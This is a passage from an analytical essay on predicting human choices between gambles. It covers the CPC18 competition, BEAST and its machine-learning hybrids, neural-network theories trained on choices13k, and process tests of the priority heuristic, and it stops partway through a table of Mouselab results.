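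Plonsky and colleagues reported the results as an equivalent number of observations (ENO), the number of people whose choices a forecaster would have to average to predict the next person as well as the model does. Suppose people's choice rates on a problem have a variance of V. If a forecaster predicts the next person from the average of n others, the expected squared error is V + V/n. The first term is there because the next person differs from the population average, and the second because n people give an imperfect estimate of that average. A model whose forecast misses the population's true rate by b has an expected squared error of V + b². The two errors are equal when n = V/b², so this is the model's ENO.

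Nobody observes the true rate. Experimenters observe an average over N people, which has a sampling error of its own, so they subtract that error first:

ENO = V / (MSE − V/N)

In CPC18, 120 people answered each test problem, and a V of about 0.1125 fits the published scores. The winning entry had a mean squared error of 0.00569, so its ENO was 0.1125 / (0.00569 − 0.1125/120), or about 23.7. A model can get a higher ENO simply because people disagree more, so ENO is useful only for comparing models on the same data.

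The winner, which Plonsky and colleagues later named BEAST-GB, combined BEAST with machine learning. The runner-up used no machine learning and had an ENO of 22.7. Only one entry used no behavioural theory, and it came 16th with an ENO of 15.2. The winner's predictions typically missed the population's true rates by 6.9 percentage points, the runner-up's by 7.0 and the theory-free entry's by 8.6.

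The organisers checked how much the ranking depended on which 60 problems were in the test by making 10,000 artificial test sets, each with 60 problems drawn from the original set, allowing repeats. Plonsky and colleagues first reported that 14 entries did not predict significantly worse than the winner, but their 2024 revision lists 11. Five entries from the revised list are below. The four of these that don't use machine learning all started from a version of BEAST that the organisers had published for entrants.

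| Rank | Error × 100 | What the entry assumes | Artificial test sets in which it beat the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.569 | An algorithm combines BEAST's forecast with its ingredients | – |
| 2 | 0.589 | The weights on expected value and imagined outcomes depend on feedback and on whether a loss is possible | 39.5% |
| 5 | 0.614 | These weights are a personal trait | 26.9% |
| 8 | 0.648 | These weights depend on feedback | 18.3% |
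| 11 | 0.692 | People consider how spread out and lopsided the payoffs are, and not only their expected value | 10.8% |

The second entry implies that the same person relies less or more on expected value as the situation changes, while the fifth implies that some people rely on it more than others do. The competition couldn't confidently separate these two accounts of how people decide, but it did give good evidence against some others. On Plonsky and colleagues' 48 held-out problems, where people knew the probabilities and got no feedback, BEAST's error was 0.0100, about half that of CPT with an error rule. Decision by sampling, in which people tally up comparisons with amounts and probabilities they remember, had an error of 0.0434.

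So the competitions narrowed the field to a group of similar models but did not single out one of them. A larger test would help, but random problems are an inefficient way to distinguish similar models because the models predict the same choice on most of them, just as adding and the lexicographic rule did for most pairs of flats. To find out whether the weight on expected value depends on the person or the situation, a competition could give the same people problems with and without possible losses, and score models on how well they predict the change in each person's choices.

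The number of BEAST variants near the top is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the eleven teams that refined BEAST did not arrive at it independently. The organisers had given every entrant working code for the model, which already predicted well, and a team with 66 hours had good reason to start from it. Nobody submitted a purely CPT model to CPC18, although one entry used CPT's forecasts among its inputs.

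### Predicting one person

CPC18's second track came closer to testing how particular people decide. The organisers picked 30 participants and withheld each one's choices on five problems. Entrants could see each participant's 625 choices on 25 other problems, as well as the choices at least 90 other people had made on those five.

The simplest forecast is that the person will do what the others did on average. None of the 12 entries beat this forecast, and the winning entry was a version of it. The organisers had also tried many statistical methods, and ideas from BEAST, without improving much on the average. For their best attempt, they borrowed a technique that online services use to predict a customer's tastes from those of other customers.

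This matters for claims about process because each person has their own decision process. BEAST describes individuals, each with their own noise and number of imagined outcomes, but the main track scored only predictions of the crowd's average. A model could get that average right with the wrong mixture of people, as the invented crowd of expected-utility maximisers did earlier. Seror's test supports this concern, since about half the participants showed patterns that BEAST did not reproduce. The second track's failure means that the competitions have succeeded only at predicting groups. It doesn't prove that the models describe individuals wrongly, because people may be too inconsistent for anyone to predict much better.

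### What the hybrids add

BEAST-GB grew out of *Psychological Forest*, a hybrid model that Plonsky, Erev and two colleagues published in 2017. The earlier model uses a random forest, an algorithm that averages the forecasts of many decision trees, each of which sorts problems by a series of questions about them. Its inputs include the payoffs and probabilities, BEAST's own forecast, and quantities that are important according to BEAST, such as the chance that one gamble will pay more than the other. For CPC18, the winning team kept these inputs and replaced the random forest with gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

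Removing either BEAST's forecast or the ingredients made the CPC18 hybrids predict worse. It wasn't obvious that the forecast would help an algorithm that already had the ingredients. Plonsky and colleagues mention a study in which Hillel Einhorn asked pathologists to list the features of a biopsy that matter for survival and to predict how long each patient would live. A statistical combination of those features predicted survival far better than the pathologists did, and adding their overall predictions didn't always improve it.

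How much BEAST's forecast helps seems to depend on the amount of data. CPC18 had only 210 training problems. When Plonsky and colleagues trained BEAST-GB on choices13k, a collection of thousands of gambles, removing the forecast made hardly any difference, but removing the theory's ingredients still did. Apparently the theory still helped by identifying what to look at, while the algorithm could learn how to combine those ingredients once it had enough examples.

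In the final account of the work, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, report that BEAST-GB predicted more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data and dozens of behavioural models. The 2024 revision puts it above 92% completeness on each of three datasets. (They count improvement over random guessing, an easier baseline than the average payoff that Fudenberg and colleagues used, so these percentages are not comparable with the earlier 95% for CPT.)

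Results on one of the three datasets show that a hybrid's accuracy may be weak evidence for the theory inside it. On gambles that other researchers had collected, BEAST with its original parameters was only 36% complete, but BEAST-GB reached 94.8%, with BEAST's forecast still its most important input. BEAST's forecasts put the problems in roughly the right order but got the rates badly wrong, and the algorithm corrected the rates. A theory that got every preference backwards would be just as useful an input because, as Plonsky and colleagues point out, a tree-based algorithm would do equally well with BEAST's forecasts reversed, so that it received 30% wherever BEAST predicts 70%.

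They are more optimistic about explaining the hybrid. Its forecasts in CPC18 correlated with BEAST's at 0.963, so they argue that BEAST's mechanisms can explain nearly all of what the hybrid predicts. This is a reasonable guide to what the hybrid will forecast, but it is much weaker evidence about people, because different formulas can produce highly correlated results. For Dawes's ellipses, adding the scores correlated at 0.97 with a formula that multiplied them.

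### Why CPT won a different contest

In 2022 He, Analytis and Bhatia compared 58 models of risky choice on 19 datasets and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. A version of CPT predicted best. The leading models all transformed both payoffs and probabilities, while most of the weakest transformed neither, so the researchers concluded that these transformations were key to predicting risky choice.

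BEAST was not among the 58 models because its forecasts come from simulation. For ease of fitting, He and colleagues included only models with a formula for the probability of each choice. Agassi and Plonsky repeated the comparison with BEAST included. They dropped four datasets, three because the files attached people's choices to the wrong problems, and one because the same problems appeared in both the training and the test data.

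They also built a less restricted version, AdaBEAST. The original gives the difference in expected value the same weight as the difference in imagined outcomes, and uses the three biased tools equally often. Its developers chose these restrictions mainly to avoid having too many parameters. AdaBEAST estimates from the data how often people use each tool. It also removes the separate expected-value term, though someone who imagines many outcomes with the unbiased tool will still come close to the expected value.

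CPT's lead depended on what the models had to predict. He and colleagues fitted each model to a person's choices and used it to predict that person's choices on other problems. AdaBEAST came fifth on problems that mixed gains and losses, where CPT did significantly better, and tenth on problems with only gains. Agassi and Plonsky then tested the models on people whose choices had not been used to fit them, as CPC18's main track had done. This time BEAST and AdaBEAST were both in the top three on the mixed problems, and neither differed significantly from CPT. On the gains-only problems, a theory based on salience came first, and AdaBEAST was not significantly behind it.

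CPT's flexibility probably explains part of this. CPT can fit one person's habits in one experiment, which helps predict that person's next choice but is less useful for predicting a stranger's. Fudenberg and colleagues' finding that CPT can fit most made-up valuations is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

The results also depended on the choice of problems. Researchers had designed many of the problems in He and colleagues' datasets to bring out particular effects, and BEAST did worst on those meant to shift people's choices through the other gambles in the set. AdaBEAST beat all 58 models on the only two datasets made up entirely of random problems. Agassi and Plonsky take this as a sign that BEAST is better suited to predicting choices in general.

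I think this goes too far. One of the two datasets comes from CPC15, the competition for which BEAST was developed. Randomly generated problems also depend on the range someone chose to draw them from. The CPC18 algorithm set the intended difference in expected value by averaging five random numbers between −20 and 20, so the two options' expected values were usually within a few points of each other. Some of He and colleagues' problems had far larger differences, and people in many of their datasets responded surprisingly little to expected value. Neither collection is a fair sample of the risks people face outside the laboratory, so we can't tell from either contest which model is better in general.

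The reanalysis is more convincing on the question of mechanism. AdaBEAST is the only model that predicted about as well as the leaders without transforming payoffs or probabilities, so He and colleagues' evidence no longer shows that a good model needs to do this. It doesn't show that people don't do it, however. Suppose someone uses the uniform tool for a share w of draws and the unbiased tool for the rest. Over many draws, a two-outcome gamble's imagined average gives an outcome with probability p a weight of

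(1 − w)p + w/2

With w = 0.3, a 10% chance counts as 22% and an 80% chance as 71%. CPT's weighting function also raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. Agassi and Plonsky reply that the uniform tool doesn't use the probabilities, so it can't be transforming them. They are right about the procedure, but the average is the same as if it did transform them. To tell the two accounts apart, a researcher would need cases where they predict different choices, such as ambiguous gambles that offer no probabilities to transform.

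### Do the winners show that people distrust descriptions?

Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026) draw a much bolder conclusion about how people decide in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations*. They write that the best models in CPC15 and CPC18 assume that people doubt the stated payoffs and probabilities. On this view, people use the description to recall similar situations, then adopt whatever strategy worked best in them. For example, someone offered an 80% chance of winning 4 might remember being misled by a good offer and consider the worst case.

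Feedback makes people more likely to choose the 80% chance of winning 4, even though someone who understood and believed the description would learn nothing from seeing the outcomes. This is hard to explain with theories in which people calculate from the stated probabilities.

But BEAST contains no memories, no measure of similarity and no variable for trust. Agassi and Plonsky say the model doesn't represent the process of recalling similar situations and only approximates its consequences. Its expected-value term uses any stated probabilities as given, which they concede is hard to justify under the theory. AdaBEAST drops this term, making it more consistent with the theory. Even in AdaBEAST, when they fitted it to individuals, the unbiased tool accounted for about 52% of draws on mixed problems and 37% on problems with only gains.

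The biased tools also have other explanations. Without doubting the experimenter, someone may treat all outcomes as equally likely because they find multiplication tiresome, or think about the worst outcome because losing upsets them. BEAST would represent all of these people as making the same choices, so its accuracy isn't evidence for one explanation over another. Experiments could help distinguish them. If distrust is the cause, letting people inspect the urn before the draw should bring their choices closer to the stated odds, but it should have little effect on someone who just dislikes arithmetic. To test the claim about memory, researchers could give people different experiences beforehand and see whether they later respond differently to the same description. The competitions ran neither test, so I regard the account as plausible but unconfirmed.

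Erev and colleagues also want to persuade journals to use competitions. They compare peer review to a game where players choose between a safe gamble, with an equal chance of 7 or 1, and a risky one, with an equal chance of 20 or 0. Players can get the higher prize only if they make the same choice as the other players who oversee them. Everyone does best if all choose the risky gamble, which is then worth 10 on average. But if everyone else plays safe, anyone who takes the risk gets 0, so a group can get stuck with the safe gamble and its average of 4. Researchers who share their reviewers' assumptions may be stuck in the same way. If the rules instead reward only players whom nobody outperforms, as in a competition, choosing the risky gamble is the only stable outcome.

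The history of the competitions supports half of this argument. An open test with an objective score exposed a weakness in CPT that decades of citations had not. It is less clear that competing made anyone more adventurous. BEAST came from the organisers, and the 12 best entries in CPC18 all built on it, so entrants seem to have adopted it as a new convention.

Erev and colleagues accept that predicting well is not enough, because a complicated algorithm can win while adding little to anyone's understanding of the psychology. They propose a second kind of competition, in which entrants describe their model on one page and independent judges use that page to work out what the model will predict for new problems. A model would score well if the judges anticipated its predictions and the predictions were accurate. This would rule out many black boxes, but a simple model that people can understand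 may still have the wrong process. For example, the equations that Hoffman fitted to his judges' ratings would have scored very well, though they may not describe how those judges reached their ratings.

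## What can be learned from a neural network that predicts better than the theories?

The only CPC18 entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th, probably because it had so few problems to learn from. A neural network passes payoffs and probabilities through layers of simple calculations, whose weights are adjusted step by step during training to reduce the prediction error. A large network can approximate almost any rule for turning gambles into choice rates. But with 90 training problems, it can fit the answers in countless ways, most of which fail on new problems. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) reports an error of 0.0739 for a network trained on the raw CPC15 problems. That is barely better than forecasting 50% every time, and more than seven times BEAST's error.

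They used BEAST to supply the missing data. They generated about 100,000 new problems, calculated BEAST's forecast for each and trained a network to reproduce the forecasts. Then they continued training on the real CPC15 choices, changing the weights only slightly at each step so that the network kept most of what it had learned from BEAST. They call this initial training on BEAST's forecasts a cognitive model prior. The network's error on the CPC15 test problems was 0.0053. A second network, trained the same way, had an error of 0.0048 on CPC18, compared with 0.0057 for the same team's winning entry. The competition was the stricter test, though, because by 2019 the answers were public and the team had tried about 20,000 network designs.

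Bourgin and colleagues also collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, which has 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems from the same range as CPC15, with an average of 16 people per problem. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. With 1% of the training data, a network that started from BEAST had an error of 0.016, compared with 0.039 for one that started from random weights. With all of the training data, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947, so the network could learn almost everything useful in BEAST from the human data alone.

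As with the hybrids, BEAST's usefulness here is weak evidence about how people decide, because the network received only BEAST's predictions, not the steps that produced them.

### Testing whole families of theories

The same group then used choices13k to compare families of theories. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) is based on 9,831 of the problems, in which people knew the probabilities and saw the results of their choices.

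Earlier researchers usually tested expected utility by picking a formula for utility, such as x^a, and estimating a. When the model failed, the formula might have been wrong rather than the theory. Peterson and colleagues let a small neural network learn the utility function and kept the rest of the theory fixed. This model, neural EU, should predict choices on these problems nearly as well as any version of expected utility can. They then relaxed the theory's other assumptions one at a time.

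The table shows the main steps. The third column is the share of problems in which the model and most participants favoured the same gamble. The errors come from *A Random Rule Model*, in which Seror (2026) retrained the models on 50 random splits of the data.

| Model | What it can learn | Majority choice predicted | Error × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural EU | How much each payoff is worth | 81.4% | 2.22 |
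| Neural prospect theory | The same, plus a weight for each probability | 82.3% | 2.06 |
| Value-based | Any worth for a gamble, given its own payoffs and probabilities | – | 1.92 |
| Context-dependent | Any choice rate, given both gambles | 84.8% | 1.34 |
| Mixture of theories | Which of two utility functions and two weighting functions suits each problem | 84.2% | 1.14 |

The ranking of the models depended on the amount of data. A neural version of CPT beat neural prospect theory when both had only as much data as earlier experiments provided, but it was slightly worse on the full dataset. BEAST did best with little data but fell behind the context-dependent network with more. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small datasets have kept psychological theories simpler than human behaviour is.

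Comparing families in this way gives stronger evidence than comparing individual theories. For the woman choosing between flats, ruling out one set of weights still left others. But if a network that searches over all possible weights still predicts badly, that is evidence against the whole family. The argument assumes that training found something close to the best member of the family, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

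### Does a gamble's worth depend on the alternative?

The largest improvement came from letting the model consider both gambles together. In Seror's rerun this reduced the error by 0.0058, nearly four times as much as any earlier step. To find out what mattered about the other gamble, Peterson and colleagues went back to a more familiar formula,

V(A) = sum of u(x, c) × w(p, d)

where c and d stand for extra information that can change how much a payoff is worth or how much a probability counts. Including the other payoffs in the same gamble hardly helped. Including the payoffs of both gambles helped a lot, and adding the probabilities of both gambles made only a small further difference.

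Choice rates for a group can't establish that people look at the second gamble and revalue the first, because that is a claim about process. Suppose half of a crowd prefers an 80% chance of 4 to a sure 3, and also to a sure 2.90. The other half prefers either sure amount to the gamble. Everyone prefers 3 to 2.90. Since the crowd splits evenly between the gamble and each sure amount, a value-based model has to give all three options the same worth. It therefore predicts an even split between 3 and 2.90, but everyone takes the 3.

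A context-dependent network can predict all three rates correctly, even though nobody in this crowd values an option differently because of what it is paired with. The example is plausible, because Peterson and colleagues found that the problems where the network most outperformed the classic theories included those with one gamble clearly better than the other.

They partly answer this objection with choices on another 1,000 problems from new participants. The results were similar when they evaluated the models on individuals, which differences between people can't explain. But a single person whose taste for risk varies from one choice to the next would behave like the crowd, taking the gamble half the time against either sure amount and never choosing 2.90 over 3. BEAST produces context effects in another way, by comparing the gambles draw by draw. The results are therefore good evidence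 against models in which every gamble has one fixed worth and people's errors depend only on the difference in worth, but they don't show which of the remaining processes is at work.

### Using a network to repair a theory

A network that outperforms a theory shows that the theory is missing something, but its thousands of weights don't reveal what. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, proposed a way to find out:

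1. Train an unconstrained network on a large dataset, and use its accuracy on held-out choices as an estimate of the noise ceiling.
2. Fit a simple theory to the same data.
3. Find the cases where the theory and the network disagree most, and look for something these cases have in common.
4. Add it to the theory, refit, and repeat until the two models make nearly the same predictions.
5. Test any new effect in a separate experiment.

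Researchers have long improved models by studying their largest errors. Here, unusually, they look for those errors by comparing the theory with the network instead of with the data. Suppose 60% of people in general would choose an option, the theory predicts 50%, and 75% of a small sample choose it. The theory appears to be wrong by 25 points, but 15 of those are due to chance. A network that has learned from many similar problems might predict 62%, which differs from the theory by 12 points, much closer to the true error of 10.

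Chance matters more when a researcher picks the worst errors from a large dataset. If 100 people answer each problem and their choices are evenly split, sampling error is typically about 5 percentage points. The largest sampling error will be around 14 points in a set of 100 problems and around 20 points in a set of 10,000. A researcher who studies the worst cases in the larger set will therefore see mostly noise.

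Agrawal and colleagues put this into equations. Let f be the true choice rate, g the theory's prediction, n the network's prediction and y the observed rate, which is f plus noise with variance σ². Then, averaging over problems,

(y − g)² = (f − g)² + σ²

(n − g)² = (f − g)² + 2(f − g)(n − f) + (n − f)²

The theory's true error is (f − g)². Agrawal and colleagues argue that the network is a better guide to this error than the data when the last two terms of the second equation add up to less than σ². This eventually happens as the dataset grows, because the network's own error, n − f, shrinks. But the condition isn't quite enough, because a network that merely copied the theory would satisfy it and never disagree with the theory. In practice they trusted the network once it predicted better than the theory, which a copy could not do.

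They tried the method on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should save. They used about 15 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. In their starting theory, a group's value is the sum of the utilities of its characters, such as a man, a girl or a dog. A group loses value if the car must swerve to save it, or if its members are crossing illegally. The theory had 22 parameters and the network had more than 3,000.

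Statisticians often guard against needless complexity by penalising a model for each parameter, but such penalties hardly matter with this much data. Under the widely used Akaike information criterion, a model trained on 12 million choices can offset the penalty for 3,000 extra parameters by improving its average log-likelihood by just 0.00025 per choice. The network scored better than the theory on this criterion, so a researcher who relied on it would have kept the network and learned little about moral judgment.

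The theory's largest error against the raw data was on a dilemma with four people on one side and a dog and three cats on the other. More than 99% of the 649 participants apparently chose to kill the people. Both the theory and the network predicted the opposite. Agrawal and colleagues present this as an example of noise, but chance alone could hardly produce it in a sample that large. A fault in the records seems more likely. The network was useful because it had learned from many similar dilemmas, but generalizing from them could also hide a real reaction to an unusual combination of characters.

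Studying the disagreements led them to add principles about how the two groups differ, for instance in age or sex, which closed much of the gap to the network. They also identified three subtler effects, involving criminals, age and responsibility, and confirmed them in preregistered experiments, for which they recorded their predictions in advance.

These experiments provide evidence, in addition to predictive accuracy, that the effects are real, but they don't show that people add up utilities and subtract penalties. The repaired theory and the network make similar predictions using very different calculations, as Hoffman's two equations did. The Centaur team later applied the same procedure to its own model.

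### A mixture of theories

Peterson and colleagues repaired prospect theory in a similar way. The theory did badly when one gamble was clearly better, and also when people had to choose between a likely loss and a very uncertain outcome. The researchers guessed that people use different strategies for different problems, and built this idea into the mixture of theories model.

The model has two utility functions and two weighting functions. After training, one utility function treated gains and losses alike, and the other gave losses more weight. One weighting function left probabilities unchanged, and the other exaggerated small ones. Two further networks take both gambles as input and set how much of each function to use. When one gamble is clearly better, the model skips these steps and predicts a fixed choice rate learned from the data.

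The idea that people switch strategies is a claim about process, but the model's success doesn't confirm it. If the model uses 60% of the loss-averse utility function on some problem, that figure is as ambiguous as a choice rate of 42%. It could mean that people switch strategies or that everyone is moderately loss-averse. People do seem to differ a good deal. *To each their own theory* reports tests of more than 20 theories on each of 300 people. Almost every theory fit some people best, but the mixture of theories explained the most overall. Peterson and colleagues also adjusted the mixture to individual participants, and its error on their other choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory.

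The parts of the model are also hard to interpret separately. When Peterson and colleagues trained neural prospect theory, which has a single weighting function, it exaggerated small probabilities much less than psychologists usually find. In the mixture, one of the two weighting functions exaggerates them about as much as the classic studies suggest. Both models were trained on the same choices, so the apparent distortion of probabilities depends on what else the model contains. The researchers call the mixture a descriptive theory and expect that turning it into a process model will take "human ingenuity".

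The context-dependent network's accuracy, which the mixture matched, was too low an estimate of the ceiling. In Seror's tests, gradient-boosted trees, the kind of algorithm behind BEAST-GB, had an error of 0.0096 on the same problems, compared with the mixture's 0.0114. Much of the remaining error is probably sampling noise. If people disagree about as much as they did in CPC18, averaging over 16 of them leaves an error of roughly 0.007 that no model could remove. Any such ceiling also applies only to a particular dataset, since *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* reports that networks trained on choices13k predict laboratory choices poorly.

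### Rules in place of networks

The mixture has a much simpler rival. Seror's model contains 12 fixed rules like those in *How Many Mechanisms*. Each rule recommends one gamble or abstains. The only thing the model learns is how much weight to give each rule, depending on 12 features of the problem, such as the difference in average payoff. Its forecast is

P(A) = weight of the rules that recommend A / weight of all the rules that make a recommendation

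This model's error was 0.0117, almost as low as the mixture's.

Seror offers several kinds of evidence besides accuracy. To test how restrictive the models are, Seror shuffled the real choice rates among the problems. The mixture still fit the shuffled training data, with about a fifth of the error of a constant forecast, while the rule model did no better than the constant. Seror also proves that choices can determine the weights if people choose by these rules and the weights depend on the problem's features as the model assumes.

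The results give reasons to doubt those assumptions. Two rules, always choosing the left gamble and always choosing the right one, together received 54% of the weight. Seror interprets this largely as inattention among online participants, but the two rules also pull forecasts towards 50%. At these average weights, the model predicts that a gamble will be chosen only about 73% of the time, even if every other rule recommends it. Seror accepts that the two rules may be absorbing errors the model can't otherwise explain.

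A second way of estimating the weights, which follows the proof more closely, gave the left and right rules only 23% of the total weight and raised the main salience rule's share from 9% to 23%. A statistical test also rejected the assumed link between features and weights for nine of the eleven rules it covered. The rules are a compact and fairly reliable way to forecast these choices, but we can't yet tell from the data how often people use each one.

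### Searching for formulas

A computer can also search for the theory's formula. In symbolic regression, a program assembles formulas from variables and operations such as addition and powers. It keeps those that predict well for their length, then recombines and alters them. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (Hong, Fan and Wang, 2026) combined this search with a language model that suggested improvements. On choices13k, the program produced versions of expected utility and prospect theory. The prospect theory formula predicted the majority choice in 82.4% of test problems, about the same as Peterson and colleagues' neural version.

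This is less impressive as a rediscovery than it sounds, because the language model had almost certainly been trained on text about prospect theory, and it was instructed to act as an expert in behavioural decision models. The weighting function it produced has the same form as one the economist Drazen Prelec published in 1998.

The formulas also have separate constants for gambles A and B, so a payoff of 4 can be worth more in one gamble than in the other. This is probably because only gamble B could have many outcomes in these problems, and the extra constants helped the formulas adjust for that. People are unlikely to value money differently because of a gamble's label.

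Hong and colleagues' main experiment is more informative about how people decide because it varied the information they saw. Each of 2,640 participants played a supplier choosing which of two customers to target with a promotion. In one problem, the promotion would raise customer A's chance of buying from 10% to 11%, or customer B's from 5% to 10%. Half of the participants saw only these percentages, while the rest also saw the resulting chances of selling to neither customer, to one or to both.

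To work out those chances themselves, people would have to do multiplications such as 0.89 × 0.95. Yet prospect theory applied to the full set of chances gave the best predictions of any ready-made model for participants who had not seen those chances. Hong and colleagues think people could not have been doing this arithmetic. If they are right, the most accurate ready-made model assumed an implausible decision process.

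The experiment supports them. When the promotion would help both customers equally, participants without the extra information favoured the customer who was already more likely to buy more strongly than participants who had it. If they had been working out the full set of chances themselves, displaying it should have made little difference. A formula that Hong and colleagues fitted to the group without the information predicted the other group's choices poorly until they added a prospect theory term for the displayed chances.

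The search found simpler formulas that predict better without using the full set of chances. One of the shortest takes the difference between the customers' chances after the promotion and raises it to the power of customer A's original chance. In the example, the difference is 0.01 and the power is 0.1, so the preference has strength 0.63. If the customers swap labels, the power becomes 0.05 and the strength rises to 0.79, although the problem hasn't changed.

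The formula helps identify which quantities matter, in this case the chances after the promotion, but probably nobody decides by following its steps. Hong and colleagues warn that such formulas may approximate behaviour very well without matching the calculations in people's heads.

### Is the noise really noise?

Researchers can also use a flexible network to test whether behaviour that a theory treats as random follows a rule the theory has missed. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which people choose between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, and then the player gets either one free choice or six. A player with six can try the less familiar machine and use what they learn in later choices. The first free choice in these longer games is less closely tied to which machine has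 paid more so far than it is in the one-choice games.

The standard model has three parameters: a bonus for the machine that offers more information, a preference for one side, and noise. It attributes much of the difference between short and long games to extra noise in the long ones. If people were following a complicated rule instead, a network should be able to learn it, and should improve on the standard model's predictions most in the long games.

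The networks did not close the gap in accuracy between short and long games. In data from 1,392 people, their average accuracy was 81.1% in short games and 73.1% in long ones, while the standard model scored 80.7% and 73.2%. When the networks also knew which person was choosing, they reached 81.9% and 75.9%, compared with 79.9% and 73.7% for the standard model fitted to each person separately. This was an improvement of about two points in both kinds of game, so the gap stayed at about six points.

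Even this improvement may not come from more complicated rules. The standard model predicted short games slightly worse when Luo and colleagues fitted it to each person separately than when they fitted it to everyone at once, which suggests there was too little data per person. A network can use what it learns from one person to predict another, which may explain some of its advantage.

In each person's first game, the standard model's accuracy was 11.3 points lower for long games than for short ones, while the networks' was 7.5 points lower. Luo and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign that the networks found some hidden structure in the long games. But the networks were less accurate than the standard model in long games, at 75.3% compared with 76.7%. Their gap was smaller only because they trailed the standard model by even more in short games, at 82.8% compared with 88.1%.

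One of Luo and colleagues' networks had a memory of only two numbers, an idea they took from earlier work by Li and colleagues. It was a recurrent network, which reads events one at a time and updates its memory after each. When predicting people included in its training data, it improved log-likelihood over the standard model by more than half as much as the best network did.

A memory this small lets a researcher plot how both numbers change after each reward and look for a strategy. But the plot can't show which quantities people keep track of, because a network that stores a and b can make the same choices as one that stores a + b and a − b. To tell these apart, a researcher would need evidence besides choices, such as whether a distraction disrupts memory for one quantity and not the other.

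A hybrid neural-cognitive model is a less drastic approach. It keeps a theory's formula for learning from rewards but replaces one part of it with a network, much as neural EU uses a network for utility. For example, if predictions improve when the network is also given rewards from several turns ago, the theory probably assumed too short a memory. This would identify the missing information, though people could be using it in many ways.

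Luo and colleagues avoid claiming that the remaining unpredictability is pure chance. Their networks were given the rewards, the earlier choices and sometimes the player's identity, but not where the player was looking or whether they were bored or fidgeting. A choice that looks random from the rewards alone might have been predictable from the player's eye movements.

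## Do the models that predict well match how people search, look and take time?

A record of what a person looked at can sometimes distinguish between two rules that always pick the same option, which a record of choices can't do. The woman choosing between flats needs every feature if she adds up points, but if she decides lexicographically, she can stop at the first feature on which the flats differ. Psychologists began collecting such process data in the 1970s and now do it mainly in two ways. A program called Mouselab hides each payoff and probability behind a box on the screen, which opens only while the person clicks on it or points at it. An eye tracker leaves all the numbers visible and records each fixation, a moment when the eyes rest on one spot.

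### A model with explicit steps

Process data are most useful for testing a model that specifies what people look at and when they stop. The priority heuristic does both. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed it as an account of how people decide as well as what they choose. For two gambles that offer only gains, it has up to three steps:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
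2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the minimum. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher maximum.

The heuristic reproduces the reversal described earlier with no adjustable parameters. In the first pair, the heuristic selects the sure 3 because the minimum gains, 3 and 0, differ by more than 0.4. In the second pair, both minimums are 0 and the chances of getting nothing (75% and 80%) are too close to decide the choice, so it selects the 4.

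Brandstätter and colleagues used an experiment with 41 students to determine the order of the heuristic's last two steps. In one problem, 88% preferred a 50% chance of €500 to a 10% chance of €2,500, as the heuristic predicts. Cumulative prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters predicts the opposite choice.

*Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues, 2013) reports that in early tests, the heuristic predicted the majority's choice better than CPT, two related theories and ten other heuristics did. The tests covered four sets of problems, 260 in all. Three of the paper's four authors had proposed the heuristic. The paper also cites a study in which CPT did better at predicting individuals' choices.

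The heuristic did badly on 48 of the CPC18 test problems, where Plonsky and colleagues report an error of 0.2378, compared with 0.0100 for BEAST. Part of the gap arises because the heuristic predicts the same choice for everyone. CPT without an error rule does too, but its error was only 0.1406. Forecasting 0% or 100% by coin toss would give an expected error of at least 0.25, only slightly worse than the heuristic's. The heuristic also came last of the five models when Plonsky and colleagues gave each model's forecasts to a random forest, which could have corrected the rates.

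Defenders of the priority heuristic don't think people use it for every problem. Applied mechanically, it predicts that people will choose a sure 3 over a 99% chance of 20. In a 2008 *Postscript*, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig say that people first look for a choice that involves no conflict, for instance by treating very similar chances as equal, and use the priority heuristic only if that fails. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, because a failed prediction may only mean that people were using a different rule.

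### What people looked up

Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008), in *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, tested whether people search for information as the priority heuristic implies. They concluded that the heuristic explains some of the variation in attention to payoffs but doesn't predict how often people move between a payoff and its probability. People need to make that move to multiply the two, but not to compare two minimum gains. Of the 28 tests, 11 came out in the direction the heuristic predicts, 3 came out in the opposite direction, and 14 were not significant.

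In their reply, Brandstätter and colleagues agreed that the test of these moves was the most important one, but disputed how to interpret it. Johnson and colleagues had divided the number of moves between a payoff and its probability by the number of moves between the same feature of the two gambles. They treated a ratio above 1 as evidence that people evaluate one gamble at a time. Brandstätter and colleagues calculated that someone who evaluates one gamble at a time should have a ratio of 4, and someone who compares feature by feature a ratio of 0.5. A group with equal numbers of each would average 2.25.

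The arithmetic is right if the researcher averages each person's ratio. If the researcher first adds up everyone's moves instead, the same mixed group makes six moves of one kind for every five of the other, a ratio of 1.2. A ratio of 1.5 could therefore favour either side, depending on how the researcher combined the data.

Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting the percentage of each kind of move. They gave 40 students 24 problems in Mouselab. They assumed that everyone first reads all eight boxes once, which takes seven moves. A person who weights and adds then makes the same seven moves again. When the heuristic's first step decides the problem, a person who uses the heuristic makes only one more move, to compare the minimum gains. The table shows the results for problems that the first step decides.

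| Move | Priority heuristic | Weighting and adding | Random clicking | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
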